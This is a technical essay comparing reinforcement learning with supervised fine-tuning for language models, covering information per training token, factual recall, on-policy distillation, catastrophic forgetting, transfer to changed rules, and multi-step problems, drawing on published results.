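Toby Ord applies this arithmetic in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimates that each token supplies about 3 bits for most of pretraining. In RL, a reasoning rollout of more than 10,000 tokens supplies less than 0.0001 bits per token, and a long agent task, which he guesses takes a million output tokens, supplies less than a millionth of a bit per token. He therefore estimates that pretraining supplies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times as much information per hour of training as RL.

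Ord checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4. Using rough sizes of 10¹² parameters and 10¹³ training tokens, he gets 3 bits of storage per token. That amounts to about 30 bits per parameter, which looks too high, since Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks stored about 2. At 2 bits per parameter, GPT-4 could have stored only 0.2 bits per token. Even that is 2,000 times the per-token ceiling for a 10,000-token rollout, so his argument still holds.

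Ord's best guess is that RL improved models so much by teaching narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches broad ones. DeepMind's Atari system became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually impeded learning another. He expects fewer unexpected abilities in areas the developers did not train on. He also lists reasons to discount the argument: the figures are only upper limits, partial credit could increase the information in the reward, and a bit of information about success at a task may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a forum comment.

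The last of these matters most. With $n$ bits, training can pick out one of $2^n$ possibilities, so 20 bits can single out one behaviour among a million. In the earlier example of a model that imitates an expert 10% of the time, identifying the expert takes only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because the model already learned everything the expert knows during pretraining.

A six-digit door code also contains 20 bits, but a model with no idea of the code needs about a million guesses on average to hit it and earn a reward, and each guess conveys about 0.00002 bits. A single sentence of training text can give the model the whole code. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, an informal report of 60 training runs, tested models on memorising a random number. With a right-or-wrong reward, the number of attempts needed grew in proportion to the number of possible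 values, while supervised training needed roughly the same few examples however many values were possible.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative blog post, also argues that the useful part of the next-token loss's gradient can be lost in noise, because most of what that loss teaches is irrelevant to whether a task succeeds. RL provides few bits, but they all concern the task. As evidence, the post cites the finding that SFT on a model's own successful answers works less well than RL, even though SFT has a loss at every token.

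That comparison supports the argument less well than it seems to. The model generated those answers itself, so in both methods the only outside information is whether the checker marked each answer correct. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the plain policy gradient is the same as the SFT gradient on the correct answers, so RL's advantage must come from something else, such as pushing the model away from wrong answers. The post's other conclusion, that RL works when few bits separate the model from the desired behaviour and that next-token training has to supply the missing knowledge first, is better supported.

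Thinking Machines Lab tested how few trainable parameters RL needs. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a model's weight matrices and trains a small correction to each, so that $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. Their width, called the rank, limits how much the correction can store. The lab trained Llama-3.1-8B with RL on about 10,000 MATH problems with 32 rollouts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 correction, with about 3 million parameters, did as well as training the whole model. In supervised training on large datasets, low-rank corrections reached their capacity and performed worse than full training.

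This fits the one-bit limit but doesn't measure how much information the model gained from RL. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 correction could store about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times the limit. The lab also notes that the limit may apply only to policy gradients. An RL method that trains a model to predict what it will observe could extract more information from each attempt.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

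DeepMind's Go and chess programs went beyond human knowledge by learning only from a reward, which seems to contradict the argument above. In the May 2025 interview with Patel, Douglas used them to argue that RL needs only compute and a clean signal to add knowledge. He called training compute a decent proxy for how much new knowledge a run adds, and he doubted that the RL runs in Yue and colleagues' study had used nearly as much compute as their base models' pretraining.

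The two positions conflict less than they appear to. The one-bit limit applies to what a model learns about the reward rule in training. In Go that rule is short, and in principle it determines the best moves in every position. No one had worked out the superhuman play that follows from the rules, but a program can by playing enough games. Much of mathematics is similar. Douglas's argument therefore works well for knowledge that a model can derive, but poorly for facts it has no way to compute, such as the notice period in a staff handbook.

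Even for knowledge a model could derive, training compute is a rough proxy for how much the model learns. A run that spends its compute on million-token rollouts receives far less information per operation than one that trains on text.

Self-play also has advantages that most language tasks lack. When two copies of a program play each other, each wins about half the decisive games, so the result of each such game provides close to one bit of information. This remains true as the program improves, because its opponent improves too. A fixed set of problems, by contrast, gives a language model little information early and late in training. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero also searched ahead at each move and trained its network to match the search result, which gave it a target at every position, whereas GRPO has only the final reward.

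In language tasks, a developer could guarantee a winner by having a judge pick the better of two answers. Every comparison would then produce a reward, but winning would mean less than it does in Go, where the same rules decide games between beginners and between champions. If both answers to 17 × 24 were wrong, the model would still be rewarded for one of them.

A language model also has far more possible moves than a Go player. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points and a pass, while a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ ways to write the next ten. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it possible to reach rewards in so large a space but also limits what RL can find. Answers very different from what the base model would write are usually nonsense and earn no reward, so training keeps reinforcing familiar ones. They offer this as a possible explanation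 for their results and did not test it separately. Their explanation suggests that Go is a better guide to what RL can do in principle than to what it will do in a typical language model run.

### Recalling what the model has stored

For factual knowledge, RL helps most with recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models to answer factual questions directly, without written reasoning or documents. The reward was 1 if another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged the answer correct. They removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so memorising training answers could not raise the score.

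These are the results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.15% | 22.79% | 21.42% |
| SFT on reference answers | 29.45% | 25.39% | 23.67% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 36.70% | 25.33% | 27.03% |
| RL | 46.39% | 36.91% | 34.12% |

With SFT, the model quickly fitted the training questions but improved little on new ones. Taking the most common of 32 answers also helped only slightly. Larger models also gained, with Qwen2.5-72B rising from 34.64% to 49.61%.

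Part of the measured improvement may come from the judge making fewer errors after RL. On 200 sampled answers, it agreed with human annotators 89% of the time before RL and 95% after. In every disagreement, the judge rejected an answer that the annotators accepted. It may have done this less often after RL because the models had learned to phrase answers more clearly. If the sample is representative, the true gain is about six points smaller than the measured one. That would still leave most of the 13 to 16 points on Natural Questions, but a smaller share of the gains elsewhere.

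The questions that RL fixed suggest that it mainly improved recall rather than adding new facts. Before RL, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question. They then looked at the questions the model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. RL fixed about 84% of these questions when at least 65 of the samples were right, about 52% when 9 to 16 were right, and between 6% and 13% when none were. A model with a success rate of up to about 2.3% could plausibly fail 128 times in a row, so the original model probably already contained some of the facts missing from its samples. The pass@k results also support this explanation. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32, and the gap was much smaller at 256 attempts.

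Training only on questions with no right answer in 128 samples achieved 83% of the full gain on average, although sparse rewards would seem to make such questions hard to learn from. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually answered correctly achieved 31%. Yang and colleagues found that right answers to the hard questions appeared during training and that RL then reinforced them. Generating a short answer with no reasoning takes so little compute that training can include many failed attempts.

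In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on trivia questions from TriviaQA, letting it reason before answering. Before training, reasoning raised its accuracy on these questions from 45.2% to 60.1%. RL added less, raising it to 70.0%, while SFT on the model's own correct reasoning reached 63.8%. On Natural Questions, which they did not train on, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9%.

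Those figures are based on scoring that accepts some variation in how the model words its answer. When only exact matches with the reference answer counted, the TriviaQA score rose 27.1 points instead of 9.9. The extra 17 points came mostly from formatting, so exact match alone would exaggerate the benefit of RL. The reasoning grew only slightly, from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and did not look consistently better. In many cases the trained model named the right answer sooner.

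Both studies found almost no improvement on SimpleQA, a test of deliberately hard factual questions. Yang and colleagues' models started between 3.6% and 5.4% and finished between 3.9% and 4.7%. Ma and Hewitt's went from 3.5% to 4.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Rare rewards and flat test scores are signs that reinforcement learning is the wrong method.

### Adding facts that are new

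The evidence favours training on text to teach a model facts it has never seen. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to answer questions about internal company documents. The model scored 18% before seeing the documents. Further next-token training on them raised this to 43%, but lowered the model's score on IF-eval, a test of following instructions, from 85% to 45%. When the training data was 70% documents and 30% ordinary chat, the model scored 36% on the document questions and 79% on IF-eval.

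Even 43% is modest for a model trained on the source. Putting the relevant page in the prompt is safer when the answers have to be right.

Training on question-and-answer pairs can also teach the model to answer confidently when it doesn't know. Suppose SFT teaches it that the notice period is 15 days. Nothing the model already knows predicts 15, so it may learn to give confident numbers for other questions it can't answer. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that during fine-tuning, models learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and hallucinated more as they learned the unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that the unfamiliar examples control how a model hallucinates, and that it can learn to admit ignorance if the answers in those examples do. Both experiments used models that are now old. The owner can easily check for the problem by asking about policies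 that don't exist, before and after training, and counting the confident answers.

### Learning from a stronger model

Another model can also supply the missing knowledge. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an RL-trained version and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek had made by training the same base model on reasoning written by its much larger R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$, while the RL-trained model's was higher only at small $k$. They conclude that distillation added reasoning patterns the base model lacked.

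That is plausible, since every token of a teacher's answer carries information from outside the student. But the comparison is between two finished models, and the distilled one had learned from about 800,000 of R1's answers. R1 had also acquired much of its reasoning through RL, so distillation partly passed on what a larger model had learned that way.

Ordinary distillation has a weakness on long answers. The student only practises continuing text that its teacher wrote, and once it makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it is in unfamiliar territory. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answer and using the teacher only to score it. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, each token gets its own advantage:

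$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The failed rollout computed 340 and 68 correctly, then added them to get 398. If the student gave "398" a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, that token's advantage is ln(0.01/0.5), or about −3.9. The correct steps before it get advantages near zero, as does the closing statement that the answer is 398, because that statement follows from the earlier text. GRPO would have penalised every token equally. On average, this training reduces the reverse KL divergence, the gap between student and teacher measured on the student's own text.

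The savings can be large. Thinking Machines Lab quotes these results from the Qwen team's 2025 report on Qwen3:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | not reported |
| Ordinary distillation, then RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| Ordinary distillation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In the lab's own run, a Qwen3-8B model that had scored 60% after SFT on 400,000 prompts reached 70% in about 150 steps. The lab estimates that reaching 70% through more SFT would have taken 9 times as much compute, or 30 times if the teacher's answers also had to be generated. Both estimates assume that the SFT trend would continue up to 2 million prompts, which nobody tested.

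A cleaner experiment started the teacher and student from the same base model. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL for 70 steps to produce the teacher, then distilled the teacher into the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute. So most of the RL run's compute had gone into finding a good strategy, and very little into storing it. Distillation saves this compute only if a teacher already exists, and here RL had to produce it first.

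The company assistant's instruction score also recovered from 79% to 83% after on-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher and ordinary chat prompts. Its score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%, although the prompts were unrelated to them. If that rise is more than noise, it must come from better recall, since this stage contained no new facts about the company.

Developers have adopted the method quickly. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose public reports describe it or something similar. But it doesn't always work. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the student and teacher need compatible ways of reasoning, and that a higher-scoring teacher may not help if it offers nothing beyond what the student saw in training. The paper also questions whether the method extends to long tasks.

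On-policy distillation also can't replace training on text when a fact is entirely new. If the student gives the wrong notice period, a teacher trained on the handbook will assign that answer a low probability, and training will make it rarer. But the right number isn't rewarded directly until the student happens to generate it. Thinking Machines Lab therefore trained on the documents before distilling.

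## Choosing between demonstrations and rewards: transfer and forgetting

Qwen3-8B lost almost half of its instruction-following score after training on the company documents. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, when training on a new task damages abilities the model already had. When SFT and RL could both teach the behaviour, the choice depends largely on what else each one changes and whether the new skill carries over to problems unlike the training ones.

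### Why a model's own answers change it less

Suppose a model answers 17 × 24 correctly in 25% of attempts. It splits the 24 (17 × 20 + 17 × 4) in 20% of attempts and the 17 (24 × 10 + 24 × 7) in 5%. If RL removes the wrong answers but keeps the ratio between the two methods the same, the model will split the 24 in 80% of attempts and the 17 in 20%. SFT on demonstrations that always split the 17 pushes the model towards using only that method, which it previously used in 5% of attempts.

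The KL divergence puts a number on the size of such a move. With $p$ for the model's probabilities before training and $q$ for those after,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

If the trained model gives only correct answers, this splits into two parts:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln \frac{1}{p(\text{correct})} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid \text{correct})\big).$$

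The term $\ln(1/p(\text{correct}))$, here ln 4, is unavoidable for a model that is always right. The other term is zero only if the model keeps the original relative probabilities of the correct answers.

| What the trained model does | KL divergence from the original |
| --- | --- |
| Uses both routes in their original 80:20 balance | 1.39 |
| Always splits the 24 | 1.61 |
| Always splits the 17 | 3.00 |
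| Always uses a correct route it used to take once in 1,000 attempts | 6.91 |

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradients with a right-or-wrong reward converge to the closest solution (the top row). Neural networks don't strictly meet those conditions, so the proof explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result of any particular run. Intuitively, RL tends to stay close because it can reinforce only what the model already writes, whereas demonstrations can come from anywhere.

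### Drift and forgetting

To see whether this matters in practice, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using SFT or GRPO with different settings. They used no KL penalty, so the RL objective did not explicitly penalize moving away from the starting model. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. The researchers compared SFT and RL models that did equally well on the new task. The RL models' scores on six older abilities, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, barely changed during training. The SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

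They then looked for a quantity that predicts the loss. The best one was the drift from the original model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi_\theta$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\text{drift} = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \ln \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \right].$$

A team can estimate how far training has shifted a model by sampling answers from the original model and measuring how much less probable they are under the trained model. This requires no data from the old tasks.

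Most of the evidence comes from a toy problem, because it allowed hundreds of runs. A small network learned to recognise clothes and to tell odd digits from even ones, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different labellings were correct. One SFT version labelled every even image 0 and every odd one 1, which is correct but arbitrary. Drift explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, compared with 58% for the best measure of change in the weights. In the language models, drift explained 71%, which is still useful but means other causes may also matter.

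The proof concerns $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, but the drift formula measures the reverse, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$. In the toy problem, the divergence used in the proof predicted forgetting almost as well as the measured one (93%).

Two further experiments suggest that forgetting depends more on the answers a model is trained on than on the training algorithm. The toy network forgot less under SFT than under RL when the SFT labels were chosen to stay as close as possible to its original outputs. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL.

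Lai and colleagues (2025) had credited RL's advantage to learning from wrong answers. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| Method | Whose answers? | Learns from wrong answers? | Forgetting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | The current model's | Yes | Low |
| Policy gradient with a plain 0-or-1 reward | The current model's | No | Low |
| SFT | Another writer's | No | High |
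| SimPO, which compares right and wrong answers | Other writers' | Yes | High |

A team that wants to limit forgetting can get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by repeatedly sampling from its own model and training on the correct answers. These results come from 3-billion-parameter models, though SFT showed the same trade-off at 7 and 14 billion parameters. The study does not explain why drift on one task should damage performance on another.

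### New rules for a card game

Forgetting affects abilities the model already had. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) studied transfer by testing whether a newly trained skill still works when the rules change. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, now an old model, on two tasks.

In GeneralPoints, the model receives four playing cards and must combine their values into an expression equal to 24. A jack, queen or king counts as 10 during training, but in the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. In V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains on compass directions such as "east" and is tested on relative ones such as "left". Both tasks come in a text version and an image version.

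Each model first had some SFT. From that shared checkpoint, one copy continued with SFT on expert answers and another trained with RL, for the same total compute. These are the scores under the new rules:

| Task | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeneralPoints, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| GeneralPoints, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| V-IRL, text (share of correct steps) | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
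| V-IRL, images (share of correct steps) | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The pattern is consistent, but "generalizes" is a strong word for a rise from 11.5% to 15.0%. SFT's collapse on V-IRL may also exaggerate how much ability the model lost. A run ends after two failed tries at a step, and the example routes begin with a turn, so a model that kept answering "east" when the correct answer was "left" would fail at the first step even if it understood the route.

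RL also did better when the pictures changed and the rules stayed the same. Training on black cards raised success on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2% with RL and lowered it to 13.7% with SFT. On streets in other cities, V-IRL success rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with RL and fell to 11.1% with SFT. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so the model completed eleven more routes with RL and one fewer with SFT.

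SFT and RL used the same compute, but their training differed in other ways. Because RL has to sample answers, the compute estimates imply that each token of RL training on GeneralPoints took about three times as much compute as a token of SFT. The SFT copy therefore trained on about three times as many tokens, all of them following one rule. RL also used a checker that flagged wrong answers so the model could try again. RL raised the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one try per problem and by 5.99 points with ten. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included errors and the checker's messages, and performance under the new rule still fell. They attribute this to SFT itself, but those examples also came from a single rule.

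RL still needed some SFT first in experiments by Chu and colleagues. When they applied RL straight to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer. A little SFT fixed the format, so the checker could extract answers to reward. But after too much SFT, one checkpoint was so overfitted that it got fewer than 1% of V-IRL steps right under the new rule, and RL could not restore its performance.

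### How much SFT is too much?

Memorization may depend on how long SFT runs and what the examples contain, although the paper's title presents it as a property of SFT itself.

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) criticise studies such as Chu and colleagues' for starting from models whose pretraining those researchers did not control. For *EvoLM*, they trained more than 100 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with known data at every stage. The SFT and RL problems came from the same mathematics sources but did not overlap. Outside mathematics, they tested the models on code, logic, tables and common sense.

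For a 1-billion-parameter model and 100,000 SFT examples, mathematics scores rose until about 8 passes through the data. Scores outside mathematics also rose at first, but they peaked at 2 to 4 passes and then declined. With a single pass, mathematics scores kept improving as the number of examples grew from 50,000 to 400,000, while the other scores fluctuated and sometimes fell. RL added less to models that had already had more SFT.

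RL after SFT usually raised scores on both mathematics and the other tasks. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the mathematics score rose from 22.0% to 27.8% and the score on other tasks from 27.9% to 29.6%. These results don't directly compare RL with SFT, because RL was applied after SFT and used additional problems. Without a stage of pretraining on mathematical text before SFT, RL sometimes left the model worse than SFT alone.

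*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that RL generalizes better in models that handle images and text, but proposes to narrow the gap by filtering the training data. It also cites evidence that small models trained on a stronger model's answers can beat RL-trained ones at reasoning. Together, these two studies weaken the claim that SFT must memorize, but they don't show that SFT generalizes as well as RL when both have equally good data.

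### The same mathematics, opposite results

Cheng and colleagues compared RL and SFT directly on modern models. They took the Qwen and Gemma models from their coverage experiments, trained with either RL or SFT on mathematics, and tested them on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

| Benchmark | Qwen: start | Qwen: RL | Qwen: SFT | Gemma: start | Gemma: RL | Gemma: SFT |
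| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 63.0 | 25.9 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 56.1 | 38.1 | 35.9 | 32.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 65.0 | 49.6 |
| ToolUse (tool calls) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 4.1 | 43.3 | 52.6 | 9.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 22.0 | 69.3 | 68.1 | 23.9 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 0.0 |
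| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 66.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 | 67.4 |

RL on identical data moved Qwen's and Gemma's scores in opposite directions on 8 of the 14 benchmarks, although a few of those changes were under a point. One likely reason is that Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen had not. On CoQA, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage, Qwen went from 11.8% to 53.6% after training on mathematics alone, probably because it learned to answer the question and stop.

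RL also caused losses. In one ToolUse problem, Qwen's base model made a single correct call for facts about axolotls. The RL version made the same call, then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the call, which counted as a failure.

SFT hurt benchmark performance more than RL did. It lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks and Qwen's on 10. RL lowered Gemma's scores on 10 benchmarks, but the largest drop was 8.4 points, the same size as Qwen's smallest drop under SFT.

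SFT on long mathematical solutions apparently taught both models a way of writing that interfered with scoring on other tests, so some of the lower scores may not reflect forgetting. HaluEval questions take a yes or no answer, so a model that guessed would get some right. Both SFT models scored exactly zero, which suggests that the scoring program could not find an answer in their output. HEAD-QA (medical questions) and MC-TACO avoid this problem because they compare the probabilities the model gives to fixed options and require no writing. Qwen's SFT version improved on both, and Gemma's lost 4.9 and 9.1 points, far less than on most tests that required writing. A user still gets a model that fails at these tasks, but a format problem is easier to repair than lost knowledge.

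Format can't explain the whole difference between RL and SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues, who raised the same worry, compared the network's internal activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. On a scale where 1 means the paragraphs' activations keep the same relations to one another, RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56.

The learning rate also complicates the comparison. Cheng and colleagues used a rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tried overlapping ranges for both. The SFT and RL models also reached different levels in mathematics, with Qwen's SFT version scoring almost twice as high as the RL version on AIME 2024. On GPQA-Diamond, the SFT version beat both RL versions, including the one that also trained on programming (49.7%). SFT was therefore the better choice for a model needed only for mathematics and hard science questions.

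### Which strategies survive

Cheng and colleagues explain the difference with the two-stage model described earlier, in which a language model picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL keeps every strategy that earned reward, while SFT keeps the ones the teacher demonstrated.

As before, the strategies that survive for a new problem $x'$ are those with the most support from the training problems $x_i$. With $c(x', x_i)$ for the similarity weight of each training problem, the two methods differ only in what counts as support:

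$$\text{RL: } \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x', x_i)\, \mathbf{1}[z \text{ works on } x_i], \qquad \text{SFT: } \arg\max_z \sum_i c(x', x_i)\, \mathbf{1}[z \text{ demonstrated on } x_i].$$

The earlier base model tries exhaustive search 50% of the time, sorting 30% and a formula 20%. Suppose search and sorting both solve every training problem, and the formula always fails. RL eliminates the formula but keeps the ratio of search to sorting the same, so sorting's share rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. If the teacher always demonstrates search, SFT instead reduces sorting's share to zero, and the model fails any new problem that only sorting can solve.

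If the teacher always demonstrated sorting, the SFT model learns to sort every time, and it easily beats the RL model on that same new problem. A good teacher can thus supply a preference among methods that all passed the check, which the reward doesn't provide. This could explain Qwen's GPQA result, though nobody has checked which strategies the SFT model used there.

RL also doesn't keep quite every strategy that earned reward. If sorting works on all the training problems and search works on only half, search eventually disappears. But the theorems describe the result of unlimited training on problems that share no features, and Cheng and colleagues' runs were short. Some strategies that the theorems rule out will therefore survive in practice.

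### A teacher the student can follow

The outcome of SFT depends on the teacher, and a demonstration that suits one student can be very different from what another would produce. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is why Gemma forgot more than Qwen. The demonstrations came from a larger Qwen model, so their strategies were probably closer to the smaller Qwen's own than to Gemma's.

That explanation is plausible and fits the link between drift and forgetting, but two models and one teacher aren't enough to establish it. Gemma, with its instruction tuning, also started with more performance to lose. On CoQA it fell from 52.3% to 1.6%, while Qwen started at only 11.8%. Repeating the experiment with a Gemma teacher would distinguish between the explanations.

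Before training, a team can compare the average log probability per token that the student gives to the demonstrations with the average it gives to its own correct answers. A large gap suggests a risk of drift if the student is trained on the demonstrations.

### Making the choice

The order below puts the cheap checks first.

1. Write the tests before training. They should cover the abilities the product depends on, plus four that suffered in these experiments: following format instructions, making tool calls, judging whether a statement is true, and refusing harmful requests. Add a version of the new task with changed rules. Score the original model on all of them, and read some failures to separate bad format from missing ability.

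2. Check the reward by hand. Read a hundred answers that it accepts and a hundred that it rejects. RL will amplify any mistake that the model can exploit. Count how often a group of sampled answers contains both right and wrong ones, since RL learns little from the other groups.

3. Check the demonstrations for correctness and for variety. If they all follow one rule or one method, add others, or expect trouble when the rule changes.

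4. Measure how far the demonstrations are from the student, with the log probabilities described above.

| Reward | Demonstrations | Reasonable choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable, and the model sometimes succeeds | Poor, or far from the student | RL, after a little SFT if the format is wrong |
| Reliable, but the model rarely succeeds | Good | Brief SFT, then RL |
| Unreliable | Good and close to the student | SFT for two to four passes |
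| Unreliable | Good but far from the student | SFT at a low learning rate with some general data mixed in, or a closer teacher |
| Unreliable | Poor | Improve the data or the reward before training anything |

When the reward is reliable and the demonstrations are good and close, it is worth running both methods on a small scale, because the evidence doesn't favour either one in general. Saving checkpoints throughout, and recording the drift and old-ability scores at each, lets you compare an SFT checkpoint with an RL checkpoint that has the same score on the new task. Comparing the final checkpoints would mix up the effect of the method with the effect of how long each one ran.

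## Training for problems the base model almost never solves

Even with a reliable reward, a model learns nothing from a problem if every rollout fails, and the problems where this happens are often the ones it most needs to learn from. Developers use several methods to make it more likely that some rollout succeeds, including training on easier problems, giving hints, allowing longer answers and training for longer.

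People disagree about what to call the result. Setlur and Kumar, of Carnegie Mellon University, contrast sharpening with discovery, in which RL leads a model to solutions that the base model would practically never sample. But one training run can be both, for example when a problem has many steps.

### Sixteen steps in a row

Suppose a problem takes 16 steps, the model gets each step right with probability $s$, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. If the steps are independent, the model solves the problem with probability $s^{16}$.

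| Success per step | Whole problem, one attempt | At least one success in 256 attempts | Groups of eight with a right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.03% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 57% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 99.9% | 20% |
| 90% | 19% | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 95% | 44% | over 99.9% | 99% |

If RL raises the success rate per step from 60% to 95%, the result can correctly be described as either sharpening or a new ability. It looks like sharpening at the level of single steps, because the model already got most of them right. It looks like a new ability when the model attempts the whole problem 256 times before and after training, because it will usually fail every attempt before and succeed in nearly half of them after.

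The table also shows why the choice of training problems matters. When the model gets each step right 60% of the time, only about one group in 440 contains a right answer to the full problem. If the first four steps were a separate problem, the model would solve it 13% of the time, and two groups out of three would contain a success. Training on the shorter problem can therefore improve the model's accuracy per step until it starts to earn rewards on the full problem too.

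However, the formula assumes that the model knows which steps to take. If it lays out the right plan with probability $q$, its chance of success is

$$P = q\, s^{16}.$$

If $q$ is one in a thousand, even a model that performed every step perfectly would solve the problem only 0.1% of the time. Practising single steps raises $s$ but doesn't necessarily raise $q$, which may explain why experiments on combining skills have produced conflicting results.

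### Practising single steps

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations and tested them on expressions that chain two to five operations. They used four unusual algebraic systems so that memorised answers would not help. In one, each element is three letters, with A counting as 0 and Z as 25. Combining two elements adds the letters in matching positions and wraps round after Z, so A,C,Z combined with B,B,C gives B,D,B. The other systems use coded whole numbers, knitting instructions and Rubik's Cube moves.

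Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models on 12,800 one-operation problems, using 100 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per question. They classed a test problem as out of reach if the original model failed all 128 attempts, and as solvable if at least one attempt in eight succeeded. RL moved 22.6% of the out-of-reach problems into the solvable group, where the average success rate was about 60%. As the product formula predicts, the product of the success rates on the separate steps correlated well with the success rate on the whole expression, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

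This is good evidence that improving individual steps can help a model solve longer problems, but 128 failed attempts are only weak evidence that the base model can't solve a problem. In the paper's example, a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time and so solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. It would have a 27% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. With as many attempts as the largest budgets in the coverage studies described earlier, the base model might have shown many of these "new" abilities before training. Those studies also mostly used competition mathematics, which base models know well, while these systems were unfamiliar and left far more room to improve.

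Some of the gain may come from learning the rules or the answer format rather than from better algebra, since the average reward began near zero even though every training problem had only one operation. Testing the original models with a few worked examples in the prompt would show how much of the gain this explains.

Wang and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma got worse at some operations they had previously done well, while Qwen largely avoided this. RL maximises the average reward, so a large gain on common problems can outweigh the loss of a few skills. This tradeoff can also reduce coverage on a benchmark while accuracy rises.

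### When the model has to combine the skills itself

In those tests the expression listed the operations in order, so $q$ was probably close to 1. Results are worse when the model has to work out how its skills fit together. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to teach models pairs of mathematical skills separately. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both.

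*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that the model needs some training on combining steps before RL starts. Its problems are chains of finite-field calculations in which each result feeds into the next. RL on chains of three to five parts brought substantial improvement when the SFT data included two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part.

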